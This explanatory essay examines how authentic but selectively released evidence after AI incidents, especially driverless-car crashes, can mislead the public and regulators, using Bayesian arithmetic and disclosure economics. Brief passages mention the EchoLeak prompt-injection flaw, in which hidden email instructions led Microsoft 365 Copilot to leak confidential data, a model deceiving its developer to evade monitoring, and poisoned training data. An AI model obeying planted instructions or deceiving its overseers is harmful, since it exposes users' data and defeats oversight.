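# How the evidence released after AI incidents can mislead the public and regulators

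## What incident evidence is and who controls it

Incident evidence is any record or account that people use to judge what an artificial intelligence (AI) system did in an incident, and why. Examples include a dashcam clip from a self-driving car, a vehicle's sensor log, a page of a chatbot conversation, a company's blog post and a police chief's remark to a reporter. Few of the people who judge an incident were there, so they depend on what others choose to show them. Often the company that built or ran the system makes that choice, but police, plaintiffs' lawyers, journalists and official investigators do too. Evidence that is authentic in every detail can still leave people with a false belief.

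*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is a common starting point for defining "incident". It defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which "the development, use or malfunction" of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and the legal protections around them (including labour and intellectual property rights), property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and misuse counts as use, so a chatbot conversation that ends in a user's breakdown can qualify. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an AI hazard, a term that includes near misses.

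Other definitions of an incident cover different events, and the legal ones decide which events a company must report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report harm that has happened. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most capable models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even when nobody has been hurt. Under either law, outsiders face much the same problem of evidence.

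### From the event to the belief

In an invented case, a driverless taxi turns right across a cycle lane on a wet evening and knocks a woman off her bicycle, breaking her collarbone. One company, the developer, wrote the driving software, and another, the operator, runs the fleet. Fifty seconds before the impact, the taxi had stopped behind a parked van, and a remote assistant on the operator's staff had approved a path around it. That path brought the taxi to the junction at an angle that pointed its front camera away from the cycle lane. A side camera had the cyclist in view for four seconds. The software tracked her throughout that time but predicted that she would give way. It flagged a collision risk and braked only half a second before impact.

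Information about this collision goes through six stages before the public forms a belief about what happened: capture, retention, selection, release, narration and interpretation. It can be lost or changed at every stage.

The record of an incident contains only what people or devices captured, so it can have gaps from the start, often without anyone having hidden anything. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 in which Ford cars were steering themselves in a hands-free mode under the driver's supervision. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), one stream of the data that the first car sent to Ford stopped about five and a half minutes before the impact. In the second crash, the forward camera's images were a second apart, and a car travelling at 72 miles an hour covers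 some 32 metres in that time. Ford's data programs did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told the regulator that, as a result, Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later, from a social media post. The NTSB noted that there was no federal rule on recording such data.

Driverless cars usually record more. A California bill, as published on LegiScan, requires a separate device that stores sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. In the invented case, a device built to that minimum would record the whole turn but miss the remote assistant's involvement by 20 seconds.

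Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence inside AI systems in nine layers by how fast it disappears. The first to disappear is the working memory of the chips that run the model, which the next request may overwrite. Next is the assembled context, the exact text and data the model had when it acted. Ordinary logs, if logging was on, sit in the middle. The trained model and its training data last longest. Company policy largely determines how long logs are kept. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that the AI company Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it.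 If an injured person finds a lawyer in the sixth week after an incident, the logs may already have been deleted.

Selection comes next. The taxi's record holds several camera feeds, the software's log and the remote assistant's messages, and from all this the operator's press office picks twelve seconds from the front camera. (The procedure behind such a choice, stated or not, is its selection rule, and it affects how much the clip can prove.)

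A release is the part of the record that a given audience sees, and one record usually yields several releases because different audiences get different parts. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has formal rules for this split in car crash reports. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report serious crashes within five days if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. Hitting a cyclist is enough to require a report. The company may claim confidentiality for three fields of the form: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within the conditions its makers designed it for, and the narrative of the crash. In the narrative, the company brackets the words it wants to protect, and the reporting website replaces them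 with a redaction notice in the public copy. So the taxi's operator could describe the remote assistant's decision to NHTSA and, if it claimed that passage as a business secret, the public would see only the notice. The company has to justify the claim, and NHTSA can reject it.

Narration is the wording that accompanies the released evidence. The operator's statement that "the vehicle braked as soon as it identified a collision risk" is true, but it leaves out the four seconds of tracking. Interpretation is what the audience concludes from the evidence and narration. Viewers see a bicycle enter the frame half a second before the picture shakes and conclude that the cyclist appeared suddenly.

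### Four separate faults

Evidence can go wrong along this route in four ways, and each calls for a different check.

- Fidelity is how closely a recording matches what was there to see, hear or measure. Rain on the taxi's lens smears the bicycle's lamp into the glare of a shopfront, though a person on the kerb could easily tell them apart.
- Completeness is how much of the relevant record a release contains. The twelve-second clip begins after the remote assistant has approved the path.
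- Integrity is whether a record has stayed unaltered since its creation. An engineer's export script rounds the log's timestamps to whole seconds, and braking and impact now appear simultaneous.
- Interpretation can be wrong even when the evidence is sound. A reporter takes the log entry "object tracked" as proof that the software recognised a cyclist, when the label covers anything that moves, plastic bags included.

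People often confuse these, usually by treating proof that a file is unaltered as if it settled the rest. Investigators can detect changes to a file with a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint computed from its contents. The twelve-second clip could match its hash and still leave out the remote assistant. Conversely, blurring a bystander's face alters a video but need not mislead anyone about the crash.

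Nobody in the taxi story has lied, and perhaps nobody meant to mislead. The press officer chose the front camera because it faces the road, and had never heard of the remote assistant, whose messages are held by another team. Real data can also mislead without anyone intending it. A carmaker's duty to report a crash to NHTSA begins when it gets notice of the crash from any source, so makers whose cars transmit crash signals will tend to hear of more crashes, and report more, than makers whose cars do not. The NTSB found that makers differed in how many incidents they reported and in how they had learned of them, and it judged NHTSA's data likely incomplete. Ranking carmakers by these reports may therefore penalize the best-informed ones. A company's motive matters a great deal for blame, but such a ranking can mislead readers whatever the motive.

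### Who can collect what

How much an investigator can find out depends first on what evidence they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort access into three kinds. With white-box access, an investigator has the model and its training data. With grey-box access, they have records of the system in use but cannot inspect the model. With black-box access, they have only the system's inputs and outputs. The table shows the access Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe for the developer, the deploying firm and the regulator, and adds the public's access in US vehicle crashes under NHTSA's rules.

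| Party | What it can collect | What it usually cannot reach | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (white-box) | The model, its training data and settings, training logs, logs of the system in use | In principle nothing, except what no one recorded | A detailed causal account that it can reproduce |
| Deploying firm (grey-box) | Logs of use, the instructions given to the model, the documents it searched, its actions, the system's configuration | The model's internals and training data | A partial reconstruction with probable causes |
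| Regulator or outside investigator (black-box) | Inputs, outputs, timing, visible behaviour, and whatever the companies hand over | Anything internal, without the provider's cooperation | Findings about behaviour, with low confidence about causes |
| The public (US vehicle crashes) | Monthly crash data with redactions, police reports, news coverage | Redacted narratives and most logs | That a crash happened and how severe it was; often not why |

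Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples, with high confidence. The firm can show that a corrupted document in its own store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can establish that the assistant behaved harmfully, but not whether the model or its inputs were to blame. It then learns that the provider has updated the model. The evidence that best explains a failure thus tends to be held by the party furthest removed from the people harmed.

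The scheme describes the access each party starts with, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that its framework has not yet been tested on a body of real investigations. In practice, access is fragmented. A company that both builds and runs its cars has the access listed in two rows of the table. When different companies fill these roles, neither may have all the evidence. The taxi's developer could replay the turn and truthfully report that the software followed an approved path, while the operator could truthfully report that its assistant approved a path the software had proposed.

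Outsiders may be unable to explain even a well-publicised AI failure. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Using only public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the assistant's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own or had told them apart and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the activity logs and the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. Public incident databases do not fill this gap. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor picks up incidents from news outlets (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*), so a count of its entries partly reflects press coverage.

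### What a regulator can demand and the public cannot

A regulator with legal powers can get more than black-box access. NHTSA can order a company to answer specific questions, and an incomplete, late or untruthful response to its crash-reporting order can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can limit a fleet's size, location and speed, or the weather in which it drives, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. It can also send notices requiring a manufacturer to submit information about risky vehicle behaviour, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

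A regulator with these powers needs a first report mainly as a reason to look further. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) rejects suggestions that the agency require independent verification of crash reports. The agency argues that verification would add burden and delay, and it wants reports while the evidence is fresh. It also checks police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints, and can investigate further where a case warrants it. The agency calls the scheme an early-warning mechanism and says it was not built for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. For example, the scheme does not collect total fleet mileage.

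This position is reasonable for a body that can ask follow-up questions, but members of the public rarely can. Someone deciding whether to ride in a driverless taxi, or whether the regulator is doing its job, has to rely on what is released, and often wants to compare companies. Consumer Reports argued that crash narratives help researchers and the public understand how a crash occurred, and that details of a crash on a public road should rarely if ever be confidential. NHTSA answered that it must follow federal law on business secrets and personal data, but will keep reviewing what it can release. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported in September 2026 on two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons. NHTSA's procedure gives the agency the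 full text of such reports, but a Tesla owner about to switch on the same feature has only the redacted version.

The injured cyclist stands somewhere between the two. She can sue, and a court can order the companies to produce their records, but she may first have to show why she needs them. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) call this a Catch-22, because the claimant cannot justify access without information that only access would provide. The companies hold the logs and models, as well as most of the expertise and computing power needed to make sense of them. Much of the supporting case law concerns older software and may apply imperfectly to modern AI. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings with disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples, and in 21 of them the court declined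 to compel disclosure. In one case where a court did grant access, the defence had pointed to a similar program, FST, whose code contained a design choice that overestimated the likelihood of guilt and could not be seen in the program's documentation. The defence could make that argument only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered the release of FST's code.

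## Why true but selected evidence misleads

Suppose the driverless taxi's operator answers its critics by publishing five extracts from the software's log, and in all five the software behaves well. The extracts are unaltered, but how much they should change anyone's mind depends on how the operator chose them. In simple cases, we can calculate how much.

The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising beliefs, a person multiplies the odds they held before seeing the evidence by this ratio. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the software was at fault starts at odds of 1 to 1. If the new evidence is four times as probable when the software was not at fault, the odds that it was not become 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.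 Evidence with a ratio of 1 to 1 should leave the odds unchanged, however reassuring or alarming it looks.

### Twenty segments of a log

In a hypothetical example, the taxi's log has 20 segments, and everyone agrees on what the log would look like under each hypothesis. If the system was at fault, 10 segments look bad (showing a late reaction or a wrong prediction, for example) and 10 look good. If it was not at fault, 2 look bad and 18 look good, since even sound software sometimes performs poorly.

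An independent engineer draws five of the 20 segments at random, and all five look good. There are 15,504 ways to choose five segments from 20. If the system was not at fault, 8,568 of those choices contain only good-looking segments, so this result had a 55% chance of happening. If the system was at fault, only 252 choices do, so the chance was 1.6%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 34 to 1, and a reader who began at even odds should now be about 97% sure that the system was not at fault.

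Now suppose the operator's press office reads the whole log and picks five segments because they look good. These could be the same five segments that the engineer drew, but the press office could have found five good-looking segments whether or not the system was at fault, since even the worse log has ten. The ratio is therefore 1 to 1, and the reader should still be at even odds.

The same arithmetic applies to evidence selected by an accuser. A lawyer for the injured cyclist obtains the log and publishes two segments that look bad. If the lawyer had drawn them at random, they would be strong evidence: 45 of the 190 possible pairs are both bad if the system was at fault, compared with one pair if it was not, a ratio of 45 to 1. But the lawyer looked for bad segments, and the log would contain two whether or not the system was at fault, so the ratio is again 1 to 1.

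Selected evidence can still prove something if there is enough of it. A system at fault has only ten good-looking segments, so eleven would clear the operator, however the press office chose them. A system that is not at fault has only two bad segments, so three would prove the lawyer's case. The operator needs more segments than the lawyer because good ones are common whether or not the system is at fault, while bad ones are rare when nothing is wrong. In a real incident, nobody knows the counts this exactly, so the thresholds are less clear.

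Readers usually do not know how a company chose which evidence to release. They can allow for this by weighing the possibilities, as shown in the table for the five good-looking segments.

| How the segments were chosen | Chance of seeing five good ones if not at fault | Chance if at fault | Ratio for "not at fault" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 55% | 1.6% | 34 to 1 |
| 90% chance of a random draw, 10% chance that someone picked good ones | 60% | 11% | 5.2 to 1 |
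| Even chance of either | 78% | 51% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Someone certainly picked good ones | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| Companies not at fault draw at random; companies at fault pick good ones | 55% | 100% | 0.55 to 1 |

Even a small doubt about whether the segments were chosen at random greatly weakens the evidence. A reader who is 90% sure that they were should still cut the ratio from 34 to about five, because if the log is bad, five good segments are more likely to come from cherry-picking than from a random draw. And if only companies at fault select what they release, a spotless release counts slightly against the company that made it.

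A selection rule can have this effect even if nobody chose it to support a particular verdict. For example, someone who searches thousands of AI agents' transcripts for certain keywords and publishes the matches is also selecting evidence by its content. The effect on the ratio depends on whether the rule makes good-looking or bad-looking items more likely to be published, and by how much.

### Counting the choice as evidence

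Under the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's requirement of total evidence, anyone judging how well the evidence supports a hypothesis must use all the evidence they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* traces the principle to a work of 1950. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, used it to solve a puzzle about a patient, John Jones, who has a streptococcus infection and receives penicillin. Almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin, so Jones seems almost certain to recover quickly. But Hempel shows how to define another group of patients, also including Jones, in which almost nobody recovers quickly. Both arguments start from true statements, but they support opposite conclusions.

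The arguments conflict only because each uses part of what is known about Jones. Under Carnap's principle, someone may reason from part of the evidence only if the rest would not change the result. Hempel writes that it would not be rational for an investigator to rely on "evidence he knew to be selectively biased". He also notes that a partial selection does no harm in a valid deductive argument, because the premises guarantee the conclusion and no further evidence can weaken it. The argument from the eleventh good-looking segment is deductive in this way, since a system at fault could not have produced that segment.

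The operator's engineers, who have read all 20 segments, plainly break the rule if they base their verdict on five. A newspaper reader is in a different position, because the reader's evidence does not include the other 15 segments. But it does include the fact that the operator chose to release these five.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a "clever arguer" who is trying to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to lie but lets him leave out any fact. If each true statement is valid evidence, an arguer with enough true statements to choose from could seemingly make a buyer believe anything.

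Yudkowsky explains this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker chose those three flips in advance, there is an 89% chance that the coin favours heads. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is 6%. If the speaker wanted to name any three heads, the chance is about 59%, since a coin with either bias will usually produce at least three heads in ten flips. So the listener should ask how likely this speaker was to give this report under each hypothesis, rather than how likely the three heads were.

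The same reasoning explains the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host then opens another door to reveal an empty room. Whether the contestant should switch to the remaining door depends on the host's rule for opening doors, even though the contestant sees the same empty room under each rule. If the host always reveals an empty room, switching wins two-thirds of the time. If the host always opens door two, whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, switching always loses.

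Why a source stops giving evidence also matters. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky argues that a listener's confidence should rise with each good point the clever arguer makes, then drop sharply when the arguer moves to the conclusion, because the listener now knows that no more points are coming. Another commenter adds that if lightning kills the arguer after the opening sentence, the listener has learned almost nothing, since the arguer did not choose to stop there. Similarly, a press release that ends after five segments supports the operator's account less if the operator had no more good segments than if a website limited the length of the post.

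Readers still shouldn't dismiss everything an interested party says. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" to reject any unwelcome evidence, especially when people already know their own side's best arguments and have no reason to think better ones are missing. If blue stamps are more common on boxes with diamonds, a blue stamp is still evidence of a diamond, even if an interested party points it out.

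### Why silence ought to give a company away

An operator whose log held 18 good-looking segments could have published 11 of them and proved its case, so readers have reason to ask why it stopped at five. In 1981 two economists studying sales independently showed that, under certain conditions, buyers who ask questions like this should force a seller to reveal everything. Economists call this argument unravelling.

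*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives an example with boxes of apples. A buyer knows that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague but is not allowed to lie. If the label says "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. The seller foresees these conclusions, so does best to state the true number.

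*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a more general version, called a persuasion game. An interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated company, holds several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport. A buyer or regulator then makes a decision. If communication costs nothing and the decision-maker can tell when the party is withholding information, the decision-maker does best to assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The party therefore discloses everything.

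For a company after an AI incident, the argument needs six premises:

1. The company knows what is in its record.
2. The audience knows that the company knows.
3. The company cannot get away with a lie, because others can check what it releases at no cost.
4. Publishing costs the company nothing.
5. The company always wants the audience to think better of it, and the audience knows this.
6. The audience draws the right conclusion from silence and acts on it.

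Suppose the taxi's log might contain two, four, six, eight or ten bad segments, all equally likely, and that companies with bad logs stay silent in the hope that the audience can't tell them from companies with better ones. If every company stayed silent, the audience would expect six bad segments, the average. A company with two or four would look better by publishing, so it publishes. That leaves companies with six, eight or ten, and the audience now expects eight. The company with six therefore publishes, which raises the expected number to nine, so the company with eight publishes too. Only the company with ten has nothing to gain by publishing, so the audience can infer that a company that stays silent has ten bad segments.

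Grossman deliberately chose a case in which the seller has strong reasons to mislead. His seller is a monopolist, so it has no rivals to expose it, and it will not sell to the same customer again. On his assumptions, it still cannot mislead the customer. If this held for AI incidents, selective release would not mislead the public, who could infer from a company's silence that the withheld evidence was damaging.

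Several of the premises are weak in practice, though. Grossman gives the weight of a diamond as an example of a claim that a buyer can check, and a doctor's boast, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", as one that a buyer cannot easily check. A company's statement that its software "performed as designed" is closer to the doctor's boast. A log extract is more like the diamond's weight, but only for someone who can compare it with the original log. Grossman shows that a warranty can replace disclosure when buyers cannot check quality, because poor goods break down more often and breakdowns are easy to see. An operator could similarly promise to compensate anyone its taxis injure, regardless of fault, although the promise would not reveal what happened in any particular crash.

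A company might also withhold a good record to protect business secrets or personal data. When such reasons are common, the public and regulators can't treat a company's silence as proof that its record is as bad as it could be.

### When nobody knows what the company holds

In 1985, the accounting theorist Ronald Dye dropped the second premise and showed that if the audience is unsure whether a company has the evidence, a company with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one that has no news.

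In the taxi example, suppose there is an even chance that the system was at fault and a 70% chance that a usable log survived the crash. The company publishes the log if it clears the system, and stays silent if the log is damning or was lost. Silence then raises the chance that the system was at fault from 50% to 77%. If everyone knew that a log existed, silence would raise it to 100%. Uncertainty about whether the log survived therefore helps a company that was at fault, while a blameless company that lost its log comes under more suspicion. If logs survive only 10% of the time, silence raises the chance of fault only to 53%.

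Both companies say they have no data to share. In litigation over a fatal Tesla crash, the parties disputed, among other things, whether the company held the crash data at all. A company can also affect how much doubt there is about whether it has data. If it deletes its logs after 30 days or never says what it keeps, outsiders can infer less from its later silence, whether or not the company intended this.

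Rules on record-keeping therefore also affect what outsiders can infer from missing evidence. Under a legal minimum like the one in the California bill, outsiders know that the last seconds before a collision should be on record, and a company that refuses to release them will be expected to explain why. Outsiders would still not know whether the operator had kept the remote assistant's earlier messages. They might not even know that a remote assistant was involved, in which case they could hardly draw a conclusion from the missing messages.

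### Do people read silence correctly?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) directly tests the sixth premise, which concerns the audience, with a simple laboratory game. Senders chose whether to disclose their private information, and receivers then had to act. The experimenters also asked players about their beliefs, which helped to separate mistakes from sound strategy.

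Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas successful unravelling would have led them to disclose nearly everything. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted in line with their stated beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. Withholding was therefore a sensible response to the receivers' lack of scepticism.

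Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. The public is usually in the same position after an AI incident, because newspaper readers seldom learn what the unreleased part of a log contained, and most have moved on by the time a court or an investigator publishes it. A regulator that receives unredacted crash reports year after year has a much better chance to learn, because it can compare what companies told the public with what they told the agency. The experiment was a laboratory game, and after a fatal crash lawyers and reporters may point out what a company left out to people who would have missed it. But the experiment does show that scepticism cannot be taken for granted even in a simple setting.

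### Real results and a false belief

People judge whether driverless cars or AI agents are safe from many incidents, tests and news stories, and the effects of selection can build up across them. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models how this can happen without any fabricated results, using the tobacco industry as its subject. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers a pamphlet that stressed favourable research and questioned the rest.

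In the model, simulated scientists compare two treatments. Treatment A is known to work half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, 55% of the time in some runs, but the scientists do not know whether it is better or worse than A. In each round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, share the results with their neighbours in a network, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy-makers, who do no experiments, start out doubtful about B and update on the results of the scientists they listen to. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and shows the policy-makers only those that make B look worse than A.

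Small experiments often go wrong by chance, so the propagandist always has misleading results to use. If B works 55% of the time and each scientist tries it ten times, about 26% of the experiments will show B succeeding in fewer than half the trials. If 20 scientists all test B, about five of them will honestly obtain a misleading result in each round. In many runs, the scientists came to agree, correctly, that B was better, while the policy-makers became nearly certain that it was worse.

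Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war. On average, a policy-maker's new belief in B equals the old belief multiplied by a factor from the scientists, which is always greater than 1, and a factor from the propagandist, which is always less than 1. If the product of these two factors is below 1, the policy-maker drifts towards the false belief, and a long scientific debate makes this worse because it gives the propagandist more rounds.

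The model also identifies what strengthens or weakens the propagandist:

- Bigger experiments help a great deal. With 100 trials each instead of ten, only about 13% of experiments on B would mislead, and with 1,000 trials fewer than one in a thousand would.
- A larger difference between the treatments leaves fewer misleading results to share.
- Policy-makers who listen to more scientists are harder to fool.
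- Adding scientists does not generally help if policy-makers go on listening to the same number of them. The extra scientists also produce extra misleading results, and the propagandist sees them all.

That last finding matters for AI systems that produce enormous numbers of records. A fleet that drives millions of miles will generate plenty of flawless emergency stops for its operator to publish and some alarming swerves for its critics to publish. More driving gives both sides more clips to choose from, but it doesn't leave a viewer who watches ten clips a year any better informed.

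In a second version, the propagandist pays for its own experiments and publishes only those that favour A. Its best strategy is to make each experiment as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 trials of B at a 55% success rate, it can run 1,000 one-trial experiments and publish only the failures, about 450 of them, so that B seems never to work. A single experiment with all 1,000 trials would almost certainly show that B was better. The equivalent after an incident is to cut a log into short clips, each accurate for the few seconds it covers. Sharing other people's results was cheaper and safer than running experiments, however, and in many cases more effective. A company may likewise gain more by resharing a bystander's favourable video than by producing its own.

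Genuine research on another subject can also mislead. The tobacco committee supported a respected scientist who showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. This finding was useful to the tobacco industry, which wanted attention on causes other than smoking. Similarly, the taxi's operator could release clear footage of the badly parked van that blocked the lane. The van did contribute to the crash, but the footage doesn't show whether the software should have braked sooner.

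Selected evidence can mislead even when the selection isn't self-serving. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who aims for balance and reports one result for each side in every round, repeating an old one if a side has nothing new. Policy-makers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, but in many runs they did so much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random or passed on everything. Balanced reporting never made their beliefs more accurate than these alternatives did. A broadcaster that pairs every clip of a driverless car behaving well with one of a car behaving badly gives its viewers almost no idea of how often either happens.

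The model has limits as a guide to incidents. It concerns a question that takes many noisy experiments to settle, whereas a single camera frame may settle whether a cyclist was visible. Its policy-makers also give a result the same weight whether it comes from the propagandist or a scientist, and may even count one experiment twice if they receive it from both. (Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but left the pattern much the same.) By Yudkowsky's standard, they leave out the vital evidence that someone with an interest chose what to send them.

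### Can audiences just discount interested sources?

Adults know that companies and lawyers present their own side, so perhaps they can discount what they hear and avoid harm. This objection is partly right. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy-makers might change how they update their beliefs to allow for filtered evidence, or spot a propagandist because its results look statistically different from everyone else's.

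Readers cannot easily tell how much to discount selected evidence. For the five good-looking segments, the right ratio ranged from 34 to 1 in the operator's favor to nearly 2 to 1 against it, depending on the selection rule. A reader who knows that the operator has an interest still does not know which rule it used, how long the log was, or whether a log survived. Two equally cautious readers could therefore make different assumptions and reach very different conclusions.

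Discounting selected evidence correctly does not supply the evidence that is missing. A reader who correctly gives the press office's five segments a ratio of 1 to 1 avoids being misled, but is still at even odds and knows no more about the crash than before. Someone who must decide this week whether to suspend the fleet needs more information.

A flat discount that marks every company release down to 1 to 1 would also penalise operators that let an outsider draw segments at random. They would get no more credit than operators that pick their favourites, so they would have little reason to go to the trouble. Discounting can also divide people. In earlier modelling, O'Connor and Weatherall found that some sensible-looking rules for handling unreliable sources leave a community permanently split between opposite beliefs. People who trust the company and people who trust its critics could each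 discount the other side's true evidence and never agree.

Scepticism about interested parties also doesn't protect against misleading selection by people with no stake in the outcome, such as the balanced journalist in the model or a bystander who films only the dramatic part of a crash.

Another answer, used in courts, is to let two interested parties argue against each other. Read the Sequences sets out the theory that one side or the other has a motive to present any piece of evidence, so the court should see everything. Yudkowsky rates two clever arguers as almost as good as one curious inquirer for a simple question with two possible answers, and considerably worse for a question with many sides. This approach could work very well for the taxi's log. If the cyclist's lawyer has all 20 segments, wants to find fault and can produce only two bad ones, that is strong evidence that there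 are no more.

But this depends on the lawyer having the log. The judges who refused the defence access to TrueAllele's source code left it free to argue but unable to select evidence from the code. When only the company can search the record, only the company can choose what to present from it, and the other side can only point out that something may be missing.

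## Video that shows less than a witness could see

Even unedited video can mislead viewers if the camera recorded less than a person at the scene could see. The best documented example comes from the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that the ride-hailing company Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise it and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat.

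### The police chief's account and the clip

The next day Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, described the car's videos to the San Francisco Chronicle before the public had seen them. She said that a human or a computer would have had difficulty avoiding the pedestrian "based on how she came from the shadows right into the roadway", and that Uber was probably not at fault (Fortune, 2018). A day later, when her department's investigation had only just begun, she told the Arizona Republic that the crash was "unavoidable", according to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*. The police at first had no plans to release the videos during the investigation, according to Jalopnik's *Video Shows Pedestrian In Fatal Uber Crash Stepped In Front*.

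Tempe police released a clip on 21 March. CBS News' *Tempe, Arizona Police Release Footage From Deadly Crash Involving Self-Driving Uber* gives its length as 21.8 seconds, with one view of the road and one of the operator. The clip stops just before the impact. That omission mattered little, unlike the seconds missing from the video of a 2023 crash involving the driverless-taxi company Cruise. In the view of the road, Herzberg seems to appear suddenly out of the dark. The investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), notes that she first becomes visible about two seconds before the collision. Her shoes appear first, then the rims of the bicycle's wheels.

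Moir's conclusion depended on the video showing everything a driver could have seen. If it had, her conclusion would have been reasonable. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour and was about 38 metres away when Herzberg appeared on the video. Tempe police worked out how hard it could brake on that road, and at that rate it needed roughly 22 metres to stop. That left 16 metres, or 0.8 seconds, for a driver to notice Herzberg, understand what was happening and start braking, which few people could do reliably.

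### How a camera can turn a lit street black

Every camera has a dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record in one image. Photographers measure it in stops, each a doubling of the light. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not describe Uber's camera or the road in Tempe.

Suppose the brightest part of a night scene, a patch of road under a street lamp, is 10,000 times as bright as the darkest. A camera limited to a ratio of 1,000 to 1 (60 decibels) falls short of that range by a factor of ten. The darkest areas turn solid black if the exposure preserves detail in the bright areas, and the bright areas turn solid white if it favours the shadows.

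Suppose the patch under the lamp has a brightness of 10,000 units, a pedestrian's dark coat 4 units and the road behind her 8 units. The road is twice as bright as the coat, so a person standing there may see her outline clearly. But a camera that preserves detail at 10,000 units can record nothing dimmer than 10. The coat and the road both come out black, and the pedestrian is missing from the picture until the headlights raise her above 10 units. White shoes and metal rims reflect more light than a dark coat, so they would appear first.

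Other steps can remove more detail:

- **Exposure.** If the camera lets in half as much light as it should, the threshold in this example rises from 10 units to 20.
- **Compression.** Software shrinks video files by discarding small differences between neighbouring areas, and faint differences in dark areas are easy to lose. A website may compress the file again when someone uploads it.
- **Display.** A viewer watching on a phone in a bright room may miss shadow detail that the file still contains.

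The human eye becomes more sensitive over several minutes in dim light and adjusts as a person looks from a bright area to a dark one, whereas an ordinary camera applies one exposure to the whole frame. A driver whose eyes have adapted to the night can therefore see things that a dashboard camera misses. Glare from other cars or a bright screen in the cabin can reduce this advantage, and a driver may not notice something even when it is visible.

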